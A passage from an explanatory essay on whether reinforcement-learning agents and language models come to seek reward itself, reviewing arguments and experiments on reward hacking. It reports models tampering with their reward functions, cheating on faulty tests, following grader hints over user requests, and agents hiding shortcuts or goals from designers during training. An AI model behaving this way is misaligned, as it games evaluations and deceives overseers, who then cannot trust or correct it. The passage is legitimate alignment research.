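Language models complicate this division. Their reinforcement learning may be entirely model-free, which puts them within the scope Turner set in 2023. But pretraining has already exposed them to text about tests, graders and reward, so they can have thoughts such as "the grader will accept this" from the start of reinforcement learning. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case. In a 2025 note, he wrote that he had not understood at the time that pretraining would make such thoughts possible early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback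 might well strengthen them. The argument can therefore no longer assume that a language model begins reinforcement learning with no thoughts about reward.

### Judging plans by learned value

Byrnes sets out the model-based case in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward system directly, as the rats with electrodes did.) His agent learns to predict what its actions will lead to and how rewarding the results will be, and it carries out the plans it rates highest. The true reward function doesn't score plans the agent has only imagined, so the agent has to estimate their reward from the rewards it has already received.

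Byrnes pictures this as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. If the agent gave an outcome 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the agent's desire for whatever it was thinking about at the time. The demon doesn't understand the world, so its edits are crude. Together they form a system that maximises reward, but the agent alone wants whatever past edits have made it want. That includes reward itself only if the idea of reward has received some of the credit for past rewards.

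He gives several reasons why the agent might not want reward. Credit may go mainly to events just before a reward, and the reward signal itself comes too late. The learning process may also favour simple sensory cues over abstract ideas. Finally, under a rule he calls "Finders Keepers", once the agent can predict a reward from one thing, the reward is no longer a surprise, so the learning process doesn't credit anything else that predicts it.

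We can see how this works in a small model. Suppose the coding agent values a result at

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the program works and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the log shows a 1 and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the agent cares about each. After receiving a reward r, the agent adds α(r − V) to the weight of everything that was present, where α is a small learning rate. Where the weights end up depends on the agent's history:

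| The agent's history | w₁ | w₂ | Value of a forged 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned to value working programs before it had any idea of the log | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It learned about both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It has often forged a 1, and has also often succeeded honestly | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the top row gives forgery no value, even if it knows exactly how the log works. The agent in the middle row has what Byrnes calls a *weak* wireheading drive: it wants more reward, other things being equal. It works honestly on a problem it has a 90% chance of solving, because 0.9 is more than 0.5, but it forges when its chance is only 30%. The agent in the bottom row has a *strong* drive and cares only about reward. Byrnes expects weak drives to be more common than strong ones, because many other things also receive credit.

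In this model the drive can grow. Suppose the agent in the top row accidentally writes a 1 into the log. It expected 0 and receives 1, so with α = 0.1 its w₂ rises from 0 to 0.1. It now prefers forgery on any problem it has less than about a 9% chance of solving. Each forgery raises w₂ further, while each honest success lowers both weights, because the agent now expects more reward from it than it receives. If both kinds of experience continue, the weights end up at the values in the bottom row, because only those values predict every reward correctly.

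Byrnes describes a dilemma. If the agent's value estimates become perfectly accurate, it will rate a plan to hack the reward highly and carry it out. If they don't become accurate, the agent's objective differs from the reward function, which is the definition of inner misalignment. The accurate agent is in the bottom row of the table, and the designers would much prefer the one in the top row.

He proposes judging an update by whether it brings the agent's estimates closer to what the designers intended, rather than by whether it makes them more accurate. By this standard, an update that makes hacking more attractive is bad, even though it improves the agent's predictions and, strictly speaking, its inner alignment. This seems right as a way to judge updates, but the learning algorithm receives r and not the designers' intentions, so it will still make the bad update if the agent has the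 experience that produces it. The designers would have to prevent that experience or interfere with the update. Byrnes suggests, for example, finding the concept of reward in the agent's world model and fixing its desirability at neutral.

### What people can tell us

Both sides appeal to people as the most familiar example of learners shaped by reward, but it isn't always clear which part of the human case corresponds to reward. A commenter on Mikulik's essay distinguished three levels. The first is the base objective, which for people is genetic fitness. The second is a mechanism in the brain that dispenses pleasure, or some other stand-in for the base objective. The third is the goal a person ends up with, perhaps after a lot of reflection, which may have nothing to do with pleasure or fitness. The commenter observed that rats will stimulate their own pleasure centres, but they don't alter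 themselves to believe they have left many descendants.

Turner argues that selecting agents for reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without making them want it. This is correct, but it leaves open how often such selection does produce agents that want what it selects for. A language model already has a concept of reward, whereas for nearly all of evolutionary history no animal had a concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a goal.

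The evidence about pleasure is more mixed. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading because they have learned to care about other things, such as their dogs, and wireheading would get in the way. But he accepts that some people value reward strongly for its own sake. In a footnote, he guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure counts as reward, this preference fits his definition of a reward optimizer, but he says he doesn't know how pleasure and reward are related in the brain.

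Byrnes compares reward-seeking with hedonism. A person who was corrigibly aligned with their own reward system would want whatever it was trying to reward them for, and Byrnes thinks the closest thing to this is probably a hedonist. He doesn't want AI systems to be like that, because building one would solve inner alignment but make outer alignment much worse, since the system would have a motive to game its reward. He would rather a system were motivated by something like "the intentions of the programmer". Thomas Kwa replied that the comparison with hedonism assumes a pointer must go to whatever comes immediately before the reward, when it could equally go further back, to the people who designed the reward.

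Paul Christiano considers the comparison weak evidence, because a lot happens in human brains besides a search for policies that earn high reward. To him, people's hopes for their children and their fear of death don't look like products of training on an internal reward. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning within a lifetime has an outsized influence on what people want, but he calls his account of the brain a conjecture. He would also soften Turner's conclusion to say that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. If Christiano is right, the human case is weak evidence for either side, and we could learn little about trained agents from drug addiction or ordinary restraint.

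Christiano disagrees with Turner mainly because he expects a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world to score higher if it selects actions it thinks will lead to reward than if it simply tries to complete the task. He expects gradient descent to favour the higher score. This argument does not depend on claims about people. Limited exploration might keep an agent from discovering dramatic forms of tampering, but Christiano does not find it plausible that this would lead the agent to value the task instead of the reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice.

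## How training selects between goal-seeking and reward-seeking

Christiano's argument treats training as a competition among motivations, which the highest scorer wins. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed this idea into the *behavioural selection model*. It considers each habit of thought that might drive an agent, and asks whether the resulting actions lead training to keep that habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, describes three families of motivation that do as well as possible in this competition:

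- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that comes just before selection, such as reward. The reward-seeker belongs here.
- *Schemers* want to be selected because it will give them power later. They include the deceptively aligned agent.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower drives that add up to a high score. A coding agent might want working software but also have a habit of copying in the expected answer when a test looks wrong.

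When they perform optimally, all three behave alike in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, adds that all of them would cheat wherever cheating increases reward. An agent that only wants working software gets as much reward as they do only where the tests are correct.

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra described the same pressure as one to "play the training game", which means doing whatever scores best, even if that involves lying to the people who give the scores. She argued that an agent with a benevolent goal would have to play too, because whenever it put its goal ahead of its score, training would push it away from the goal or at least from acting on it. Cotra thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that an agent trained under this pressure would care about some version of reward, but her main argument depends only on how the agent behaves, whatever its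 motive.

Whether training produces a goal-seeking or a reward-seeking agent depends on how hard each motivation is to represent, how accurate the reward is, what the agent learns first and how far into the future it cares about reward.

### The cost of a second copy

An agent that can predict what its designers want already has a description of their goal in its world model. To internalise the goal, it needs a second description in its objective, and Hubinger regards this duplication as the main drawback of internalisation. If the world model contains a million concepts, the objective can instead point to the existing description with about 20 bits. If a full description of working software takes 10,000 bits (an invented figure), a second copy takes 500 times as many bits as the pointer.

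A popular introduction to the 2019 paper had made a similar argument, but it assumed that inputs cannot change the agent's objective directly. Hubinger did not see why this assumption was needed. The introduction's writer replied that without it, an agent might revise its objective and its model of the goal together as it read, and a pointer would not be easier to create at any step. The argument seemed to need a reason for the world model to finish describing the goal first. The writer then revised the introduction so that either assumption would be enough.

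The two were discussing different things, the size of the finished agent and whether training can find it. A finished agent with two full descriptions is larger than one with a description and a pointer, whatever order training built them in. The order matters for whether gradient descent will find the pointer, because gradient descent makes small changes and a pointer is useful only once there is something to point to. An objective contains a pointer if new beliefs change what the agent ultimately pursues, so an objective that changes when the agent reads about its designers' wishes already contains one. The assumption therefore does little to weaken Hubinger's argument.

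Storing a pointer to the base objective takes less space than storing a full copy, but using the pointer takes more time. Hubinger and colleagues note that an agent with a pointer must work out what the base objective is, while an internally aligned agent can start on the task at once. A deceptive agent must also watch for chances to defect. Pressure to compute quickly therefore favours a full copy, though they say it is unclear how much extra time is needed, and it could be small on a hard task.

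It is also uncertain how strongly training favours compact agents. One argument is that training is more likely to find an algorithm that needs few parameters, because the remaining parameters can vary freely and so more settings of the network implement it. On this view, training should favour a general planner with a simple goal over a large collection of habits. Critics reply that gradient descent does not favour short programs as such, and that a rule for producing different goals in different situations can also be compact. One supporter of the compactness argument knew of no explicit evidence that a planner is simpler, and later concluded that gradient descent probably doesn't select for planners.

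Even if training favours pointers, we can't infer from the duplication argument what they will point to. "What the designers want" and "the number in the log" might each take about 20 bits to specify. Redwood Research thinks a single goal that applies everywhere has an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations. It also expects training to favour reward-seeking over scheming, because a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning ("I want reward only because it will help me later") that may weaken if training never uses it. A critic of the first claim points out that a desire to do well on tests replaces only a small part of what an agent must learn, since the coding agent would still need to know how to write programs.

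### When the reward is slightly wrong

Charlie Steiner asked Turner about an agent whose reward matches reaching the goal 99.5% of the time but always matches a button press. Turner thought his argument would hold even if reaching the goal earned nothing half the time. He thought training might be slower and might instil some other values, but he did not expect the agent to value the button unless it had pressed the button early on.

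Christiano expects such mismatches to matter. For training to select an agent for doing the task, people have to believe that the agent did it, and the agent has to receive a high reward. Human judgements are imperfect, so training will contain many cases in which some of these steps happen without the others, and an agent that cares only about the task will lose reward in those cases.

To see how much a small mismatch could matter, suppose training chooses between two fixed policies. The goal-seeker always reaches the goal and earns 0.995 on average, while the reward-seeker always presses the button and earns 1. Suppose also that training uses the *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its parameters. Each update then raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the reward-seeker by the step size times the difference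 in reward. With a step size of 0.1, the total after 10,000 updates is

0.1 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 5

The odds therefore multiply by e⁵, or about 148. If the agent behaved as a reward-seeker in 1% of attempts at the start, it would do so in about 60% at the end.

This is a toy model, and the result depends heavily on the algorithm. Under the ordinary policy gradient, with p as the reward-seeker's current share of attempts, each update raises the log-odds by only

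step size × difference in reward × 2p(1 − p)

When p is 1%, the last factor is about 0.02, so the odds move about 50 times more slowly. After 10,000 updates, the reward-seeker's share has risen from 1% to 1.1%. It takes about 108,000 updates to reach even odds.

The toy model also assumes that both policies are present from the start. If the agent never presses the button, training can't reinforce pressing it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), none of 90 training runs learned a useful behaviour that was very rare in the models' initial training data. The toy model also leaves out sampling noise and any time the agent spends thinking about its reward. Finally, a real goal-seeker could change during training. It could learn a special habit for the 0.5% of cases where the goal and the reward differ, which would make it a kludge and remove the reward-seeker's advantage.

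Scoring attempts relative to others at the same problem can make rare mismatches more important. Suppose the coding agent makes 16 attempts at each problem, half as a goal-seeker and half as a reward-seeker, and the tests are wrong on one problem in 200. The other 199 problems lead to no update, because every attempt passes. All the learning comes from the problem with the faulty tests, and it favours the reward-seeker.

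*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post by the research group Geodesic, considers a larger difference in reward, where honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and cheating always works. If the agent is equally likely to try either at first, it learns to cheat. If cheating is rare enough at first, the agent learns the honest method, but switches to cheating with enough further training. In the two-policy calculation with the ordinary gradient, the probability of cheating rises from 1% to 50% in about 2,700 updates, one-fortieth as many as when the difference in reward is 0.005. More accurate tests would therefore delay the switch roughly in proportion to how much they shrink the difference.

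Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that if training only changes the weights on a fixed set of policies, the weight on every policy that earns less than the maximum reward shrinks towards zero. If reward-seeking earns more than goal-seeking in this model, narrowing the gap would not prevent training from selecting reward-seeking unless it removed the gap altogether. The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient for unlimited time, whereas real training stops. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* provides some evidence of a drift towards reward-seeking in language models, reporting that a model's tendency to side with the grader rose over the course of reinforcement learning.

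### Training on many kinds of task

A habit of thinking about reward could be useful on many tasks at once. *Physics of RL*, a post from 2026, explores this possibility with a mathematical model in which the expected reward on each kind of task is

qs + (1 − q)l

Here q is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls l the "local skill", because it comes from habits that may work on only one kind of task. When s is higher than l, training raises q. Both skills also improve with practice. If l catches up with s before q has grown much, training stops pushing the agent towards reward-seeking.

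Training on more kinds of task can favour reward-seeking. Suppose the coding agent trains on web pages, databases and games. Knowing how to centre a heading doesn't help it with databases, but asking "what will the tests check?" may help with all three. If that habit transfers between tasks and local skills don't, each new kind of task strengthens it. In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at first, the more kinds of task it took for it to win. The relationship was close to a straight line on log-log axes.

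These results assume that reasoning about reward helps on average at the start and transfers at least as well as local skill. A commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for this reasoning, even though the reasoning would not be worth learning if the agent still needed the local skill on every task. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers well without being a form of reward-seeking, and the post's author agreed. The author calls several assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not improve performance when the agent does think about it. The post proposes experiments on language models to test the theory but does not report any.

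*Physics of RL* also defines reward-seekers more broadly, to include agents that want reward only as a means to something else. Its results therefore concern how often an agent reasons about reward, and cannot distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from a deceptively aligned one.

### What the agent learns first

A motivation that forms early in training has an advantage over one that would have scored just as well but forms later. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, expects policies to learn concrete goals before they learn to want reward, because reward is abstract and they don't usually observe it. Another participant in the same discussion added that reward comes after the decision that earns it. A gold coin or a finish line is visible when the agent decides, so the update can credit it straight away. If the agent learns to predict reward accurately only later, it will already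 have goals and a reason to protect them.

Christiano doubted that reward is so hard to learn. He argued that reward plays a central part in the training data, and that an agent that learns to predict its reward has to represent it somehow. People also care about leaving a legacy, which they will never observe.

Ngo thinks an agent's final goals should be fairly stable, while its methods change easily as it learns. An agent that discovers reward late will therefore adopt it more easily as a means than as an end. This may do no harm if the agent's earlier goal matches what the designers want, but otherwise the agent may become deceptively aligned. Ngo also allows that an agent could begin by seeking reward as a means and gradually come to want it for its own sake.

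Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar race, in which a deceptive agent has to work out the base objective before its mistakes lead training to correct its goal. Memory that lasts across episodes would help, because the agent could build on its earlier reasoning instead of waiting for updates. An update also might not correct the goal, since training might respond to a caught defection by improving the agent's planning so that it avoids detection next time.

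In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how training order affects small networks that navigate mazes. They rewarded each agent for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, then trained most of the agents on a second object. To test the agents' preferences, they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Across 108 agents, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked.

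When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, but valued the second object's other features much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that has learned to seek red things can find a red diamond by its colour, so it needs to learn little about diamonds. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences. This resembles Byrnes's "Finders Keepers" rule, and suggests that an agent that already earns its reward by seeking working software may be slow to value the log. But the maze agents did not know they were being trained, so they could not protect a goal on purpose.

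Language models start from a different position. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that they have to understand helpfulness and honesty very early, because they first learn from human writing. This makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. The same writing also teaches them about tests and rewards, so they already have the concepts for both kinds of motive when reinforcement learning begins. How often each motive drives the model's behaviour at that point matters more than when the model learned the concepts.

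A small difference at that point can grow. Suppose that at first 90% of attempts come from habits that always fail, 6% from a desire for working software and 4% from a desire for reward, and that both desires always lead to a pass. Under the ordinary policy gradient, by the time the failing habits are down to 1% of attempts, the desire for working software accounts for about 91.5% and the desire for reward for about 7.5%. If the two desires had swapped starting shares, their final shares would also be swapped, but the scores would be the same throughout training.

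This happens because the ordinary gradient more strongly reinforces whatever the agent already does more often. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that among equally rewarded policies, an early lead always grows as long as some other policy earns less reward. Under the natural policy gradient, the ratio of the two desires would have stayed at 3 to 2. Differences in reward can also counteract an early lead. If reward-seeking earned even slightly more reward, the desire for working software might not keep its lead.

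Barzdukas and colleagues also built an example in which training selected a motivation and, with it, behaviour that the training never tested. They first trained a small language model to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to 0% on B questions, although the questions differed only in their label. Because the researchers deliberately trained both characters into the model, the experiment shows that training can select in this way, but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

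### How far the concern for reward extends

Redwood Research defines an *episode* as a set of actions that share a reward. It may be shorter or longer than a conversation. For example, if the coding agent writes a program and then receives a separate reward for honestly describing any shortcuts it took, the description is a separate episode.

Ngo thinks it would be odd for training to teach an agent to want reward in general, since updates only reinforce whatever raises reward in the current episode. He compares such an agent to a person who cares about genetic fitness but doesn't distinguish between their own fitness and another species'. The agent would also behave strangely after release. Whenever its designers did not plan to score its work, its first priority would be to persuade them to add that work to the training data.

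Christiano replied that training would discourage this. Suppose that normal work earns a reward of 0.9 if the designers include it in training, which they do 1% of the time. Misbehaviour earns only 0.2, but they always include it so that they can correct it. An agent that values all recorded reward will misbehave, because it expects 0.2 from misbehaviour and only 0.009 from normal work. The misbehaviour then enters training with a low score, and the updates make it less likely. Christiano therefore expects training to favour an agent that chooses the action that would earn the most reward *if* the episode were part of training, which here is the normal work.

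This also gives the agent something to pursue after release, since designers could score any piece of its work. Turner asked what reward would mean if the agent copied itself to another server and the original lab then blew up. Christiano accepted that the idea is ambiguous in such cases, but thought it clear for ordinary work. Cotra likewise found it easy to imagine an AI asking how much reward its current episode would get if that episode were part of training.

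Ngo later narrowed his objection. He found it plausible that agents would want reward within the current episode, or would seek it to protect other long-term goals, but he doubted that they would want reward for its own sake over the long term. Redwood Research credits a similar distinction to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report on scheming separated agents that play the training game because they want reward on the episode from agents that play it for some further purpose.

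*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 post, argues that long-term reward-seeking is less far-fetched than Ngo's objection implies. People write about an AI model by name as if it were a single thing, so a model may learn to think of all its copies as itself. When it starts to want reward, it may want it for all of them. Training might do little to correct this as long as episodes don't affect one another, because a model that wants reward for all its copies acts the same as one that wants reward only for the current episode.

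When episodes do interact, an agent can lose reward by caring about more than the current episode. Suppose the coding agent passes a test by a shortcut and is then asked to report it. If it cares about future copies, it may stay silent so that the designers don't close the loophole, and lose the reward for honesty, whereas an agent that cares only about the current episode reports the shortcut and takes that reward. Updates could quite easily make the agent care only about the current episode, since only its idea of whose reward counts has to change. They could also teach it to hide its wider concern until training is over.

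Assuming that a model is a reward-seeker, the post tentatively estimates a 55% chance for the near future that the model cares only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it cares about later episodes and protects that goal during training, and a 20% chance that it cares about later episodes but does not protect the goal. These numbers are judgements, and they depend on how much training comes to involve several copies of the model working together.

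Developers select among models too, and their choices may undo some of what training favours. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an agent full control over its own training inside an isolated computer. An agent that wants only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even though its developers will then know not to release it. If the developers then train until no agent takes the offer, they may get an agent that wants working software, but they may also get one that doesn't believe the offer or that cares more about being released than about its reward.

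## Experiments that pull the goal and the reward apart

Developers can learn about an agent's motives from an honest offer of control only if the agent believes the offer. Researchers can instead arrange the training, or change what the agent sees or believes after training, so that the goal and the reward require different behaviour. Which one the agent follows may show whether it wants the task done or wants reward, but it could also be acting on a habit that training strengthened, without wanting either.

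### Changing the reward an agent sees

In 2019 Hubinger proposed a direct test in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a post from his research at OpenAI. Researchers would train an agent that sees the reward for its previous step as an extra input, which he called a *reward side-channel*. After training, they would change the reward shown there and measure whether the agent keeps pursuing the old reward or switches to the new one.

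Suppose an agent walks around a room with red and blue tiles. In training it earns 1 for each step on red, and a display shows it the latest reward. In the test, the display shows 1 for blue and 0 for red. The agent's parameters no longer change, so it can follow the new reward only by noticing during the test that stepping on blue now makes the display show 1. Hubinger therefore wanted the network to have a memory, so that it could track its reward over several steps.

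In the comments he predicted what each kind of agent would do:

| Agent | Old reward (red tiles) | New reward (blue tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure internalisation | Does well, or does badly on both | Does badly |
| Pure modelling | Does badly | Does well |

An internaliser might do badly on both because it has never stood on a red tile and seen a 0, and this unfamiliar combination could disrupt its behaviour in many ways. Hubinger was mainly interested in the result in the bottom row, and wanted to know which kinds of training would produce it.

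He suggested comparing this agent with one that never sees its reward and one that sees in advance what reward each available action would bring. The second can solve the task completely by choosing the biggest number, so it hardly needs to learn anything about tiles. He also suggested adding noise to the display, showing some function of the reward instead of the reward, or making the agent work for the information.

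The same post proposes a channel that raises the agent's reward only in the next episode, to test whether agents care about more than the current episode. A commenter wasn't sure that using such a channel would be a failure of inner alignment. A training scheme could scramble all the agent's parameters after a failed episode and otherwise leave them unchanged. If preparing for the next episode cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1%, an agent's chance of lasting 100 episodes rises from about 0.003% to 37%. This scheme would select agents that look ahead, even though the reward doesn't explicitly call for it.

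Nobody seems to have published results from the side-channel test as Hubinger described it. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation.

### Reward as evidence about the task

Suppose the agent in the room wants to stand wherever its designers want it, and treats the display as evidence of where that is. It starts out 99% sure that they want red, and believes the display shows a 1 on the right colour 95% of the time and on the wrong colour 5% of the time. Each 1 on a blue tile multiplies the odds in favour of blue by 19. The probability that the designers want blue rises from 1% to 16% after the first reading, 78% after the second and 99% after the third. After two readings the agent moves to the blue tiles, as a reward-seeker would, although it cares only about what the designers want.

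An agent could also follow a display of its reward without caring about anything. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only inputs were their own past rewards and actions, because they wanted robots that keep working when someone replaces the camera. In their simplest task, the agent moves a point towards a target and the reward rises as the point gets closer, so the agent can find the target by trying a move and checking whether the reward rose. On this task the policies did 95% as well as policies that could see the full situation. They did 66% as well at balancing a pole on a cart and 70% as well in a driving game.

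In these experiments the agent inferred its position from the reward. This worked only when the reward varied enough to reveal it, and a single number gives less information about position as the number of dimensions grows. The policies earned 99% of the maximum reward in a one-dimensional version of the target task, but 57% in a six-dimensional version.

Byrd and colleagues changed the observations and kept the reward function fixed, so their experiment isn't Hubinger's test. But suppose somebody moved the place where the number peaks. A policy that turns when the number falls and carries on when it rises would head for the new peak, and Hubinger's table would class it as a pure modeller. It might have no goal at all, only a habit of steering by the number. (The researchers also trained these policies partly to copy an expert, so reward alone did not produce the habit.)

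Adding a lever that sets the display to 1 wherever the agent is standing could separate these possibilities. An agent that understands the lever will pull it if it wants a 1 on the display, and leave it alone if it wants to know what the designers want. An agent that merely steers by the number has no reason to look for the lever. Even then, an agent that wants the *recorded* reward should ignore a display it knows to be false, just as someone who wants their pay isn't satisfied by a false payslip. The side-channel test can show that an agent follows the display, but the display is only one part of the reward process.

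### Taking the source of reward away

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, removed the source of reward. Their simulations model a child who learns from a caregiver and later must manage alone. An agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, but the training algorithm keeps updating the agent.

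An ordinary agent soon stops going to the square. A four-step trip used to yield 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 and now yields −0.18, so the updates discourage it. We can infer little from this about what the agent wanted while the caregiver was there, because the updates would weaken a desire for the green square as readily as a desire for reward.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave other agents a second network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. Once the caregiver has gone, the predictions replace the real reward:

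U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

U is the number the agent trains on, R_e is the penalty for moving, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the predicted reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. With this addition, the agents kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

The learned reward also helped agents cope with harder grids. Some agents trained with a caregiver for 6,000 episodes in grids with one obstacle, then for another 6,000 on their own reward predictions in grids with five. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner scored them by the reward the caregiver would have given. These agents did significantly better than agents whose parameters stayed fixed after the first stage, and not significantly worse than agents who still received the real reward in the harder grids. With only ten runs of each, the last comparison could have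 missed a modest difference.

In a two-player version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when the other player reached its square, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. Agents with the learned reward kept helping after the caregiver left, while agents without it stopped. The paper points out that a caregiver might more naturally reward the agent for moving the boulder. An agent that took this reward literally would learn that moving boulders is the goal. The dog trainer's reward for lifted paws has the same problem.

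When the researchers trained the predicting network on a twelfth of the data, its predicted rewards rose after the caregiver left, while the agent reached the square less often. The agent had learned to move in loops for which the faulty network predicted high rewards. In the main experiments, each doubling of the number of rewards cut the prediction error about tenfold. If that rate held throughout, training on a twelfth of the data would have made the error several thousand times as large.

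What these agents have internalised is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Hubinger and colleagues use "internalisation" to mean a change that training makes to an agent's own objective, whereas here the programmers installed a reward model and connected it to the training algorithm. The policy acts on what it sees of the grid, and R_i affects it only through updates. If the updates stopped, the policy could keep walking to the green square because it wanted to be there or out of habit, and we can't tell which from the experiment. The whole system, including the predictor and the updates, does pursue a copy of the caregiver's reward, even where that copy is wrong.

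### What a model learns from cheating

Researchers studying language models have often started with cheating and tested how far it spreads. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a curriculum of tasks that the models could game, and the models went from flattering users to tampering with reward. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) builds on that work by letting models reflect on feedback over repeated attempts. After training on the highly rewarded results, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, very occasionally edited its own reward function.

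We would not expect tampering from a model whose only goal is to do the task. A reward-seeker would tamper, but so would a model that has learned to take whatever shortcut a task offers.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the paper showed that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave in other ways. A desire for reward does not easily explain misbehaviour that earns no reward. A broader change in the model's habits, or in how it sees itself, seems at least as plausible. Outsiders do not have the parameters of Anthropic's Claude models or the details of their training, so they could not tell whether the result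 holds elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce it with open models and tools.

Some models may be more likely than others to generalise cheating from one problem to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspected that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to generalise cheating across problems. When it fine-tuned models directly on examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised the tendency much more readily. If a model cheats only on the problem where it learned to do so, we have little reason to think it wants reward.

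### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

A model can even learn to cheat from honest answers. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), a project that Turner suggested and supervised, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with tests. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test's input as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time.

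The researchers drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model to filter out any remaining cheats. They also checked the answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that the filter had missed. This left 146 honest answers, each with the reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model to reproduce them, in one of two ways:

- With the instructions still in place, the trained model cheated less than before.
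- Without the instructions, it cheated significantly more than the original model, on new problems of the same kind.

The reasoning seems to be responsible. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in half of the answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one answer, it considered hard-coding the wrong outputs if necessary but then wrote the correct program. Training without the instructions taught the model to think about the tests without being asked.

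The effect on other models depended on how much they cheated to begin with. Training on the same answers without the instructions made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. A hypothetical example shows how the same answers could do both. Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests on 10% of problems and cheats on half of those, or 5% of all problems. If training raises the 10% to 40% but lowers the share of those on which it cheats from half to a fifth, the model now cheats on 8% of all problems. If another model already thinks about the tests on 90% of problems and training leaves that rate unchanged, the same drop from half to a fifth reduces its cheating from 45% to 18%.

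For every model, training without the instructions led to more cheating than training with them. This counts against the idea that the cheating comes only from *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when the outputs don't visibly contain it. The researchers expected this transfer to fail between models with different starting points.

Turner regarded the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the thinking behind an action as well as the action. A commenter distinguished two claims. The weaker is that if a model writes out a line of reasoning and training reinforces the whole text, the model will write that kind of reasoning more often. The stronger, which Turner withdrew as a general rule in 2022, is that training reinforces whatever computation inside the network caused the answer. The experiment supports the weaker claim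 but does not settle the stronger one. The researchers agreed that training on the answers without the reasoning would be valuable.

This is the clearest case for the third reading, that the model learned a habit. No cheating answer was reinforced in training, so the updates could not have favoured cheating for a higher score. The model also doesn't behave as if it simply wanted correct programs, since it writes fewer of them after being shown only correct ones. A habit of thinking about tests, followed by a tendency to act on its own reasoning, is enough to explain the cheating. The study trained the model to imitate selected answers directly and did not use a full reinforcement-learning run, and the researchers consider it almost certain that this mechanism is not why frontier models cheat.

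### Telling a model what the grader rewards

A language model can learn about its reward from a sentence, so a version of the side-channel test is easy to set up. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. The model was a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly reports that, over the course of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions.

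Here the user has stated the task outright, so it is less plausible that the model treated the reward hint as evidence of what the user wanted. But the model may suspect a test. In other examples, models chose the user's preference because they thought graders would reward that choice, or identified the hint as a trap. An answer that follows the user could therefore come from a reward-seeking model that has a better idea of who is grading.

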